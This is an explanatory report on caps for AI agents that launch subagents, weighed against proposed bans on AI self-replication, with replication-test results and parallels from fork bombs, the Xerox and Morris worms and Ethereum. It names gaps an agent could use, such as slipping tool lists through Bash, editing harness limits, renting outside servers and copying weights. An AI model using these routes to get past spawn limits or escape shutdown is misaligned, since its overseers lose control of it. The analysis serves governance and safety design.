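# Limits on AI agents that launch other agents, and whether they can replace a ban on self-replication

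## How agents launch other agents, and what each limit bounds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools in a loop. Given a request, the model writes a tool call, such as one to open a file or search the web. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

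In many current systems, one of those tools starts another agent. The root agent is the one started by a person or a program. A subagent is started by another agent to do part of its task, and developers call this spawning. A subagent may have the same tool and spawn more subagents, so one request can grow into an agent tree, which includes the root and all its descendants in a single run. Since the model usually chooses when and how often to spawn, developers put numerical limits on the tree and restrict what each agent may do. Several proposals to restrict AI go further and would forbid AI systems from replicating themselves at all. Whether the limits could replace such a ban depends first on what they bound.

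### One spawn, step by step

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because its documentation covers the whole cycle. Suppose a developer asks the root agent to check an application's login code for security holes, and the model delegates the review to a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. The call contains a written task and, optionally, the name of a subagent type that the developer has already defined. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on the same harness, the parent passes on only that written task, so it has to include any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions the subagent will need.

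The harness applies its limits before a subagent starts. An agent in the deepest permitted layer normally doesn't receive the Agent tool, so it cannot launch another agent and does the work itself. If too many subagents are already running, the harness refuses the call and returns an error. According to Anthropic's Claude Code manual, the error includes an instruction not to retry. A developer can also set a spending cap. Once a run reaches it, the harness refuses to launch more subagents and stops those still working in the background.

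If the call passes, the harness opens a new context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. This window holds the subagent's own instructions, the written task, descriptions of its tools and usually the project's standing instruction files. It excludes the parent's conversation and the results of the parent's tool calls. The subagent then runs its own loop, in which it sends requests to the model, reads files and may launch subagents of its own. None of this intermediate material reaches the parent. When the subagent finishes, the harness scans its final message for text that imitates the harness's own markers, since the subagent may have read a web page with planted instructions, and delivers the message to the parent as a report. By default, the parent keeps working while the subagent runs and receives the report in a later turn.

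A fork is a subagent that starts with the entire conversation so far, along with its parent's system prompt, tools and model. It is the closest thing in these products to the everyday idea of an agent copying itself, though the harness copies only the conversation's text and some settings.

OpenAI offers developers a similar cycle under different names. The model calls spawn_agent to start a subagent, and each new agent receives a path that records its ancestry. For example, /root/reviewer/tester is a tester that the reviewer started. Other actions let agents message one another, assign more work to an existing subagent, wait for an update, interrupt a subagent, or list the whole tree with each agent's status. In both products, the software that starts a subagent also records which agent asked for it, and any outside check on spawning would have to build on that record.

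### Why developers use subagents

The most obvious reason for an agent to launch others is speed. Three independent reviews of the same code take only as long as the slowest one if they run in parallel, rather than the combined time of all three. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. In one test, which asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent that split the list among subagents found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step did not.

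The other main reason to launch a subagent is to keep the main agent's context clean. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a programmer building a feature in a large codebase who keeps running into side tasks, such as tracing how another service handles logins or finding an existing function that formats dates. Each leaves pages of material that the main task will never need again. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information buried under such output, and "context rot" for the decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A subagent keeps this material in its own context and returns a summary to the main agent.

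Launching subagents costs money. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text, and Anthropic's engineers put the token use of their multi-agent systems at about 15 times that of an ordinary chat. Some early versions spawned 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers responded mainly by rewriting prompts to call for one agent on simple fact-finding, two to four subagents on a direct comparison, and more than ten only on complex research. Such instructions can work well most of the time, but a model may not follow them, so only enforced limits are serious candidates for replacing a ban. In its guide for programmers, Anthropic likewise describes instructions about delegation as only steering the model, and recommends also setting limits, which the harness enforces whatever the model decides.

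### Starting an instance and copying weights

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. A provider loads the weights onto its servers and answers requests from many customers with the same loaded copy. When an agent spawns a subagent, the harness sends further requests to a model that is already running there. This adds only a context window and an entry in the harness's list of running agents. The provider's systems may load the weights onto more servers as demand rises, but the agent has no part in that.

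An AI system that copied its own weights, by contrast, would need access to the files, a machine with enough specialised chips and memory, and working software to run the model there. The copy could keep running after the original provider had shut everything down. A subagent depends on the harness and the provider. Its requests count toward the same usage limits as its parent's, and it stops when either one rejects its next request. The best reason to think limits could work is that every spawn passes through a point that someone controls. This reason is weaker when a user runs a downloadable model on the same machine as the agent, because an agent with broad access to that machine may also be able to reach the weights.

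### Four numbers and the size of a tree

An agent's depth is the number of layers it is below the root. The root is at depth 0, its subagents are at depth 1 and their subagents are at depth 2. A depth limit sets the deepest layer allowed. Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts, and a fan-out limit caps that number for each parent. A concurrency limit caps how many agents may run at once. How restrictive it is depends heavily on whether the harness counts agents per parent, per tree or per session. A total-instance limit caps how many agents may start during a run, including those that have finished.

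Depth and fan-out together determine the largest possible tree. If every agent above the bottom layer starts b subagents, the first layer holds b agents, the second b × b, and the layer at depth k holds b^k. With a depth limit of d, the number of descendants is

N = b + b^2 + b^3 + … + b^d

Multiplying both sides by b shifts every term up by one power:

bN = b^2 + b^3 + … + b^(d+1)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the two ends and leaves (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − b, so that

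N = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

When b = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the tree is then a chain of d subagents. For a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3, the formula gives 5 × 124 / 4 = 155 descendants, in layers of 5, 25 and 125, or 156 agents including the root.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |
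| 20 | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 168,420 |

These are ceilings, and an ordinary run would stay far below most of them. They do show that depth is a coarse setting. Starting from 155, allowing one more subagent per parent raises the ceiling to 258, whereas allowing one more layer raises it to 780. Removing a layer lowers the ceiling by about four fifths, because 125 of the 155 subagents are in the bottom layer.

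### What each limit leaves open

Neither a depth limit nor a fan-out limit caps the total number of agents on its own. With depth capped at 1, a root agent can still start a million subagents. If each agent may start only two others but depth is unlimited, twenty layers can hold more than two million descendants, and even a fan-out of one allows an endless chain.

The two limits together give the ceiling in the table only if the fan-out limit counts every subagent a parent has ever started. Some limits count only the subagents that are still running. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the manual for the agent program OpenClaw, describes a per-parent limit on active children. Under such a limit, a parent with five slots can start a new subagent whenever one finishes, so 155 is the most that can run at once, and the total over a day has no ceiling. Even the limit of 155 at once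 holds only if parents outlast their children. In some modes of Claude Code, a background subagent can outlast the one that started it. If a per-parent limit were the only check in such a system, the root could replace the finished parent with a new one, whose five children would run alongside the five left over.

Concurrency limits also don't cap the total number of agents a run can create. If a limit allows 20 agents at once and each runs for ten minutes, a run can create 2,880 agents a day within the limit. If each runs for one minute, it can create 28,800. The limit does cap total agent time, at 480 hours a day in either case. This cap helps control the pace of work or the load on a system, but is much less useful for knowing how many agents a run has created. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once by default, and Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total number over a session.

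The same manual contains a smaller loophole in the concurrency limit. A finished subagent can resume with its full history, and it takes up a slot without any check against the limit, so more than 20 subagents can run at once. If the harness does not count a resumed subagent as a new instance, a run limited to 100 total instances can also keep assigning work to the same 100 indefinitely.

A total-instance limit caps how many subagents a run can launch in total, which depth and concurrency limits do not. An outsider would probably ask for this number first. A limit of 100 would by itself let all 100 subagents run at once, so it needs a concurrency limit as well. It also applies only to a single run, so ten runs with a limit of 100 each could produce 1,000 subagents. If agents could start new runs, each new root agent would start at depth 0 with a count of zero.

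### What a subagent may do

Numerical limits should be paired with a rule about permissions, because a tree of three agents that can move money poses different risks from a tree of 155 that can only read documents. Inherited permissions are the tools, credentials and approvals that a subagent receives from the agent or session that started it. Under the rule of attenuation, a subagent may receive only permissions that its parent holds, and it may receive fewer.

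Suppose a parent agent can read and write a project's files, and it launches a subagent to check the code for errors, passing on only read access. The subagent cannot alter a file, even if it misjudges its task or follows instructions it finds in the code. If it can launch subagents of its own, they and their descendants can have at most read access. Attenuation at every step means that no agent in the tree holds a permission the root lacked. In Claude Code, a developer can set such a restriction in advance by listing a subagent's tools, and the subagent's session includes only those tools.

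A list of tools can restrict an agent less than it appears to, though. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* described an example research subagent, with tools for reading and searching plus Bash, which runs commands on the computer, as unable to edit or write files. A later version of the manual corrects this, stating that the subagent lacks the editing tools but can still change files through Bash. For attenuation to limit what an agent can do, someone has to work out what each tool makes possible, which is harder than checking that one list is contained in another.

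A developer who enforced all four limits and strict attenuation could state before a run how large the tree of agents might grow and what those agents might access. But the developer can change these limits between runs (in Claude Code, the depth and concurrency limits are environment variables), and a regulator does not normally see the machines where they are set. Whether such limits can replace a ban on self-replication depends on how tight and how open to outside audit they can be made.

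## What proposed bans on self-replication say about subagents

Limits on subagents can replace a ban on self-replication only if it is clear what the ban would forbid, and the wording of the main proposals is less settled than the term "self-replication" suggests. The best-known red lines do not mention subagents. Whether a proposal would forbid a coding agent from starting three subagents, for example, depends on whether it prohibits copying or the ability to copy, what counts as a copy, and whether human approval makes copying lawful.

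### The operative words

Later proposals most often cite the wording of the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), often called the Beijing statement. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries. The first of the statement's five red lines prohibits any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

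Since the line prohibits the ability, a system could breach it without ever making a copy. The scientists would also require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line, for example through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate this to the authorities in their own country.

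In September 2025 two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. The call, signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One of the organisers' examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This also limits capability, but it drops the requirement of human assistance. On the same page, the organisers summarise the Beijing line as restricting systems that can replicate "without human oversight". That wording is weaker still, because a person can oversee a process without approving any step of it. The organisers do not endorse any specific red line, and they leave the definitions to later talks between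 scientists and diplomats.

A World Economic Forum article (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that AI systems must not engage in. This wording prohibits the act, so a system that could copy itself but never did would comply.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, is a plan to prevent anyone from building such systems for 20 years. The blogger starship006 (2024), who considers the plan's conditions fairly burdensome, lists four of them: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. An unbounded AI is roughly one whose capabilities nobody can reliably bound before it runs. Self-replication is not one of the four conditions, though a model that moved its weights to an outside machine would have broken out of its environment.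 ControlAI has drafted a bill for the UK parliament, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Some legislators in the United States have treated self-replication as a subject for research, in provisions that would not themselves prohibit anything. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would require a federal plan for overseeing advanced AI that includes an analysis of "self-replication capabilities" that emerge in testing. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a House bill, would go a little further and fund research into ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman.

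The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and does not mention self-replication. The bill also covers systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*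 (2026).

| Proposal | Act or capability | What counts as a copy | Role of human approval | A coding agent with three subagents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| IDAIS, Beijing statement | Capability | Exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability | Needs approval and assistance | Unclear, and within the ban on a broad reading |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example | Capability | No definition | Explicit authorization is enough | Depends on what counts as authorization |
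| World Economic Forum, example | Act | No definition | Only unauthorized copying is off limits | Probably outside |
| *A Narrow Path*, four conditions | Capability | No mention of copying | No exception in the four conditions | Probably outside, unless the agents improve AI systems |
| Sanders and Casar, bill | Capability | No mention in the sponsors' summary | Federal approval for advanced AI, none for superintelligence | Depends on the model's abilities, with or without subagents |

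### Whether three subagents are three copies

Suppose the coding agent has to check a program's login code and starts three subagents to review different files. If "AI system" means the model's weights, the agent has copied nothing, since all four agents send requests to a model that the provider has already loaded. If it means a running agent with its own instructions, tools and context, there are now three new systems. When these use the same model as their parent, the Beijing statement's clause on "similar or greater abilities" seems to apply to them, and a fork would be close to an exact copy of its parent.

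Under the broad reading, a subagent that runs on a smaller model with read-only tools would fall outside the clause because it is less capable than its parent. A thousand such subagents might together do far more than the parent could alone, but they would still fall outside it, because the clause compares each new system only with its maker and has no test for the group.

Human approval is just as hard to define. The user asked for a code review and may not know that subagents exist. The developer turned on the tool that launches them, perhaps months earlier. If approval has to come before each launch, a tree of 155 subagents needs 155 decisions, and a person who faces that many prompts will probably stop reading them. If a general setting is enough, the approval covers a tree of any size. Approval would be more informative if a person gave it before the run and specified how many subagents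 it covers, how deep the tree may go and what the agents may access. The ban's exception for human approval would then include those limits.

The Beijing statement's requirement of "assistance" is harder to meet, because a harness launches subagents without human help. If operating the servers counted as assistance by the provider, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because a model that copied its weights to a rented machine would also be using servers that people operate.

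How a developer can comply with a ban on capability also depends on whether the capability lies in the harness or the model. An agent cannot launch others if its harness does not provide the tool for it, even though the same model could do so in a different harness. A developer could therefore make an agent product comply with the Beijing wording by changing a setting. That would not work for a model able to steal its own weights, because such a model might bypass the harness. The capability for this kind of copying belongs largely to the model, and limits on launching agents do little to prevent it.

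The American bill shows how banning a capability can outlaw current AI systems. Its sponsors said in a press release that today's models can already hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, as Reason points out, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are developing now. That may not trouble the sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development. But a replication ban with a similarly broad test would cover ordinary coding tools as well as models that escape, and the Beijing statement was probably aimed at the latter. A workable ban would need a definition of copying that distinguishes between them.

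### The case for a flat prohibition

A prohibition is easy to state, which matters in a treaty. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that would spend years arguing over whether 20 or 200 agents is too many might quickly agree that no AI should copy itself without permission. One unauthorized copy would be enough for an inspector to establish a breach, whereas a numerical limit requires agreement on what to count and over what period. A rule about weights can be simple, such as "No model may move its weights to a machine that its operator did not choose", which needs no number. A rule about subagents loses much of this simplicity because it has to define a copy.

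Proponents of a ban can also argue that companies tend to raise numerical limits over time. A company whose customers want larger agent trees has a commercial reason to raise its limits, and there is no obvious point at which one more subagent becomes unacceptable. Anthropic changed the depth limit in Claude Code three times in 2026. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Fast Company South Africa, 2025) reports that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, fears that a few organisations with vast computing resources could cross dangerous thresholds before legal safeguards exist. A ban is less exposed to this pressure only if its approval exception is narrow, because a company that may approve as many copies as it likes can expand its approvals as easily as it can raise a limit.

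The most persuasive argument for a flat ban is that a provider can cut off a subagent but not a copy on a stranger's hardware. Suppose a model has made 100 such copies and investigators shut down 99. If the remaining copy and its successors can each make one more copy a week, there will be 128 copies after seven weeks. A limit of ten would help little, since any one of the ten could start the process again, so the only sensible limit for copies out of reach is zero. Campaigners for red lines therefore want developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross them, instead of relying on liability after the harm, Fast Company South Africa reports.

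However, some of what proponents fear would not involve an escape. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a company that automates its own AI research with a system that works around the clock and probably replicates itself. It cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that advanced AIs could make thousands of copies of themselves. The company could approve all those copies and run them on its own servers. Most of the proposed red lines would permit this because they ban only unauthorized copying, whereas a limit on the number of instances would restrict it.

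### What replication tests have measured

A ban is more urgent if models can copy themselves out of their developers' reach. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite expert forecasts from a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation. The median forecast was that AIs would be able to replicate and spread on the internet in 2027, with late 2025 as an early possibility.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure this ability more directly with RepliBench, published in April 2025. The researchers divided replication into four steps: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining model weights, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. They wrote 20 families of tasks covering these areas and tested five leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15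 of the 20 families, and in 9 when tested only on the hardest version of each. Models could rent cloud servers and extract model weights protected by simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). This is a reasonable measure of danger when failed attempts have no consequences, but in a real escape a failed attempt might alert someone. The tasks also test the four stages separately, and a real escape requires all of them. If the chances were independent, a model with a 60% chance at each stage would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13).

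The trend is more worrying than the early scores. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the best models of 2025 had a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. These results predate the models of 2026. The tests measure what a model can do when a researcher assigns the task, not how often it would try unprompted.

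RepliBench tests abilities such as obtaining weights, renting a server and passing an identity check, none of which an agent needs to spawn a subagent. The results therefore support strict rules on access to weights and outside computing power much more than a ban on subagents. They also mean that a limit on spawning cannot rely on the model being unable to get around it.

### What a substitute would have to deliver

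Any limits that replace a ban would have to cap the number of agents. Copying differs from most other things a program might do because the number of agents can grow, and approving it without specifying a maximum leaves that growth unlimited. The cap would have to apply to the total number of instances across all runs, and it would have to be zero for copies of weights outside the operator's control.

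A substitute for the ban would also have to limit what the agents can do. The Beijing statement's clause on "similar or greater abilities" reflects a concern with what a new system could do, as well as with how many there are. The statement also has a separate red line against AI systems that unduly increase their own power and influence. Attenuation addresses only part of this, because a root agent that can read the model's weights or rent servers may still pass those permissions to its subagents. A substitute would need to withhold those permissions from every agent in the tree, including the root.

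People would have to be able to stop every instance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes among its examples a "termination principle", which would prohibit systems that humans cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the American bill would let a new federal department order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or make them inoperative. Carrying out such an order on an agent tree requires a complete list of running agents. If background subagents can outlast their parents, stopping the root leaves them running, and a scheduled job could start more agents even after all the current ones are stopped. A very large tree that ends when the provider revokes a single credential might therefore meet this requirement when a small tree with one forgotten member does not.

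Finally, the developer would have to prove that the limits held. A depth and fan-out ceiling could count as one of the "quantitative guarantees" that IDAIS would accept from developers, since anyone can calculate the largest tree of agents that the settings allow. That calculation assumes that the harness applied the settings throughout the run and that no agent started another by other means, so an outsider would need records of what ran. Those records could not come from the agents' own reports, because another of the Beijing red lines concerns systems that mislead regulators about whether they can cross the other lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* wants any treaty to include auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. A rule based on limits would need both at least as much as a ban would, because a single extra agent could breach it.

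## Earlier computing: process limits, two worms and Ethereum's call depth

Ordinary operating systems already provide some of the controls needed to replace a ban, including a cap on the number of running copies and a way to stop them all at once. Programmers built these tools long before AI agents existed because software that starts more software can accidentally overwhelm a machine. The history of such limits on single computers, networks and the Ethereum blockchain gives some idea of when they work.

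### Fork bombs and the kernel's count

On Unix and its descendants, such as Linux, a running program is a process, and any process can create a copy of itself by calling a function named fork. The copy can carry on with the same program or load a different one. Programs fork routinely. For example, the program that reads a user's typed commands forks to run them. A fork bomb is a program that does nothing except fork. If every process forks once per round, one process becomes 2^n after n rounds, which is more than a million after 20. The machine usually runs out of room for processes well before then, and the user can no longer start any program, including one that might stop the bomb.

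A cap on memory would not reliably prevent this. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the reference documentation for one of Linux's systems of limits, notes that a fork bomb will probably exhaust the supply of processes before it reaches a memory limit. The kernel, the core of the operating system, therefore counts processes directly. Agents may need a separate count too, because a spending cap that suits a few expensive agents could allow many cheap ones.

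The kernel's older limit applies to each user. When a process calls fork, the kernel checks how many processes that user already has and refuses the call with an error if the number has reached the limit. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* describes two values for each limit. The kernel enforces the soft limit, and the hard limit is the highest value to which an ordinary process may raise the soft one. An ordinary process may lower its hard limit, but only a process with administrative privileges can raise it again.

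According to GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage*, each process inherits its parent's limits, so a program cannot escape a limit by forking. Forking doesn't provide a fresh allowance either, because the kernel counts all of a user's processes together. With a limit of 100, if each process could start 100 others, there could be 10,100 descendants after two generations. The shared count keeps the user's total to 100.

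This limit has two gaps. A runaway program can use up the allowance that the same user's other programs need, and the kernel doesn't enforce the limit on the administrator's account. Linux's control groups, or cgroups, address the first gap by letting an administrator cap the number of processes in a chosen group. The administrator writes each group's cap into a file named pids.max. A new process starts in its parent's group. Groups can contain other groups, and a group's count includes every process in the groups below it.

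In an example from the Linux kernel's *Process Number Controller*, an administrator caps a group at two processes and puts a command shell in it. The shell tries to run two commands at once and fails, because that would exceed the cap. The administrator then moves the shell to a subgroup with no cap of its own, and the attempt fails again because the parent group's cap still applies.

An administrator can let an ordinary user create and arrange subgroups without giving up control of the total. The user cannot write to the file that caps the top group, and cannot move a process out of that group because doing so would require permission over the group above. As Heo puts it, "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent". Each layer can tighten the limit it received but not loosen it, which is attenuation applied to a number.

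The kernel also records the highest number of processes a group has ever held and how many times the cap has blocked a new one. An administrator can use one instruction to kill every process in a group and its subgroups, including any that fork while the kernel carries it out. Someone killing a fork bomb's processes one at a time might never catch up. The per-user limit and pids.max both cap the number of processes that exist at once, so neither limits how many a program starts over a day. Lowering pids.max below the current count blocks new processes but leaves the existing ones running.

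For AI agents, the harness takes the kernel's place, and the comparison works well as long as every spawn goes through the harness. But a process can create another process only through the kernel, whereas an agent with internet access may be able to rent a server, schedule a job with another company or call a second AI provider. The kernel on the agent's original machine doesn't count any of that work. It can also miss subagents on its own machine, because a harness can manage many agents within one process while their models run on the provider's servers.

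A fork bomb also follows the same code whether or not a fork succeeds. An agent can read the error message and decide to try another way to start the same work. On a developer's laptop, it could simply raise the limit if it can run commands with administrator privileges.

### The Xerox worm

Around 1980, Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote programs designed to copy themselves between computers. The centre had more than 100 machines on one network, and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described a worm as a single computation spread over several machines, each holding a copy of the program called a segment. Every segment carried the number of machines the worm was supposed to occupy. The segments regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, and one of them looked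 for an idle machine and copied the program there.

The worms had narrow permissions. A machine had to accept a request before it loaded a segment. The researchers also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, to protect data on disks that colleagues had left in idle machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test the mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. The researchers suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that each new segment crashed almost immediately. A crashed segment sent no reports, so the worm stayed below its target size and kept looking for another machine. Nobody could tell which machines were still running segments, and some machines were in locked rooms.

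The researchers had prepared for something like this. They used a separate control program to send a message over the network that stopped every worm, but 100 dead machines remained around the building.

The target size failed as a limit because it counted only live segments. It was also a goal, since the worm replaced any segment it lost. In agent terms, the worm had a concurrency limit but no total-instance limit. If an outside program had allowed it only 20 starts, it could have crashed at most 20 machines.

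A worm could also exceed its target size without any corrupted code. Shoch and Hupp described a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a network cable. If someone disconnected the device joining the two halves, each segment would treat the other as failed and start a replacement on another machine. Once the halves were reconnected, the worm would occupy four machines instead of two. More generally, if a network splits into k parts with at least one segment in each, the worm can grow to k times its target size.

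Keeping count inside the worm also took many messages. Each segment sent its status to all the others, so n segments needed n(n − 1) messages per update, or 6 for three segments and 9,900 for 100. When the researchers wanted many machines quickly, they had one worm launch several others of three segments each. This produced a small tree whose size depended on how many worms the first one was programmed to start.

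The researchers later wrote a separate "worm watcher" that monitored the network. It could shrink or shut down a worm that grew beyond set limits, and it kept a log of changes in each segment, which helped them work out what had gone wrong. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. The watcher was probably not the only reason, because the researchers had also improved the segments' own checks. For example, a segment that kept failing to receive reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down.

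### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris began to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the worm reached thousands of them and disrupted work for days. Morris had tried to stop it from accumulating copies on the same machine, because duplicates would make it easier to detect and could crash the computer.

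The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court opinion in Morris's criminal case, explains how the check worked. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and it was supposed to go ahead only if the computer reported none. But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by having them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

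Morris underestimated how often the worm would check for existing copies. It duplicated itself anyway after one in seven positive checks, so 70 positive checks on a machine would leave about 10 extra copies there. Those copies then checked other machines, so the number of checks grew with the number of copies. If each copy got seven positive checks an hour, for instance, it would produce one duplicate an hour on average, and the total would double every hour. The one-in-seven exception therefore removed the limit on the number of copies.

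Spafford reports that some machines became too loaded to do any work, and that others failed when they ran out of swap space (disk space that serves as extra memory) or room for new processes. A fork bomb does much the same to a single machine. The worm also had no equivalent of Xerox's emergency message. A group at Berkeley published steps to halt it less than 12 hours after its discovery, but the instructions spread slowly because some sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves.

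### Limits inside and outside the copying program

The two worms' limits failed for different reasons. Shoch and Hupp wanted their limit to work, but they relied on the malfunctioning program to count its own copies. Morris had a reason to weaken his, because a check that always worked would have let every system administrator easily keep the worm out. A limit enforced outside the program avoids both problems, because the kernel can refuse a fork whether or not the process is working properly, and whatever its author intended.

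Xerox's emergency stop message came from a program outside the worm, but code inside each segment had to obey it, so a segment in which that code was corrupted might have kept running. The kernel can kill a group of processes without their cooperation. For AI agents, a message asking every subagent to finish depends on the subagents obeying it, as Xerox's did, while a provider can cut off the model without their cooperation, much as the kernel kills processes.

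A prompt that tells an agent to start no more than five subagents is an inside limit. A limit in the harness is outside the model, but a coding agent that can edit the harness's settings file may be able to change the limit for the next run or even the current one. To prevent this, developers would need something like the kernel's separation of privileges, in which a program cannot write to the place where its own limit is stored.

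Outside limits also cover only what the enforcing program can monitor. The worm watcher monitored one organisation's local network, and a kernel counts processes on its own machine. This matters especially because both worms copied their code to other computers, so they are more like a model that copies its weights than an agent that spawns subagents. Xerox's experience suggests that people can supervise that kind of copying on machines they control. The Morris worm gives little reason to think that a numerical limit would help once copies are running on strangers' machines.

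Both worms were easier to contain than a capable agent might be. They spread by fixed methods, which defenders could block once they understood the code. An agent facing the same defences could look for a method its developers had not considered.

### Ethereum's call depth

Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly maintain a ledger and run small programs stored on it, called contracts. One contract can call another, which can call a third, so calls have a depth, as agents do. Every operation uses gas, a unit that the person who submits the transaction pays for. When the gas runs out, the operation fails.

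Contracts could once pass all their remaining gas to the contracts they called. Each call used little gas, so a chain of calls could grow extremely long, and Ethereum capped its depth at 1,024 to protect the software that ran the calls. RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* explains that when a chain reached this depth, its last call failed, so whoever submitted the transaction could make a chosen call fail.

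An auction contract might refund a losing bidder and then delete its record of the debt. An attacker's contract calls itself until only one layer remains, and then calls the auction. The auction runs in that last layer, so its call to pay the refund fails. If the auction's programmer forgot to check for failure, the contract deletes the record anyway and the bidder loses the money. Each call was then charged only 40 gas, so the calls needed to reach the limit used only about 41,000 gas.

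*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016), a proposal by Ethereum's co-founder that the network adopted, raised the price of a call to 700 gas. It also let a contract pass on at most 63/64 of the gas it had left after paying for the call. The cap of 1,024 remained, but a chain of calls would now run out of gas first. Buterin put the practical maximum depth at about 340.

The proposal contains the numbers needed to check this. If G_n is the gas available at depth n, the next contract down receives at most

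G_(n+1) = (63/64) × (G_n − 700)

Adding 44,100, which is 63 × 700, to both sides turns this into a simple repeated multiplication:

G_(n+1) + 44,100 = (63/64) × (G_n + 44,100)

After n calls, therefore,

G_n + 44,100 = (63/64)^n × (G_0 + 44,100)

The proposal recommended a limit of 5.5 million gas for each block, the batch in which Ethereum processes transactions, so no transaction could start with more. Setting G_0 to 5.5 million and G_n to zero gives

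n = ln(5,544,100 / 44,100) / ln(64/63) ≈ 306.9

The maximum is therefore about 306 calls, not 340. If each call used 400 gas, the maximum would be 342. The proposal adds 300 gas to each call for loading the contract's code, so Buterin may have calculated the depth before adding them. The discrepancy matters little in practice because both figures are far below 1,024.

A later technical note from Ethereum repeats the calculation with a block limit of 30 million gas and a minimum of 114 gas per call. It gives a depth of 792 without counting the gas that the calls themselves use, and 528 when counting it. The equation above gives 529.

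| Starting gas | Cost per call | Depth, ignoring call costs | Depth, including call costs | Published figure |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 5.5 million | 700 | 569 | 306 | about 340 |
| 5.5 million | 400 | 605 | 342 | none |
| 30 million | 114 | 792 | 529 | 528 |

Real chains are shorter because contracts also need gas for their own work. The same note puts the true limit for 30 million gas below 500. Doubling the starting gas adds only about 44 layers, because each layer loses at least a 64th of the remaining gas.

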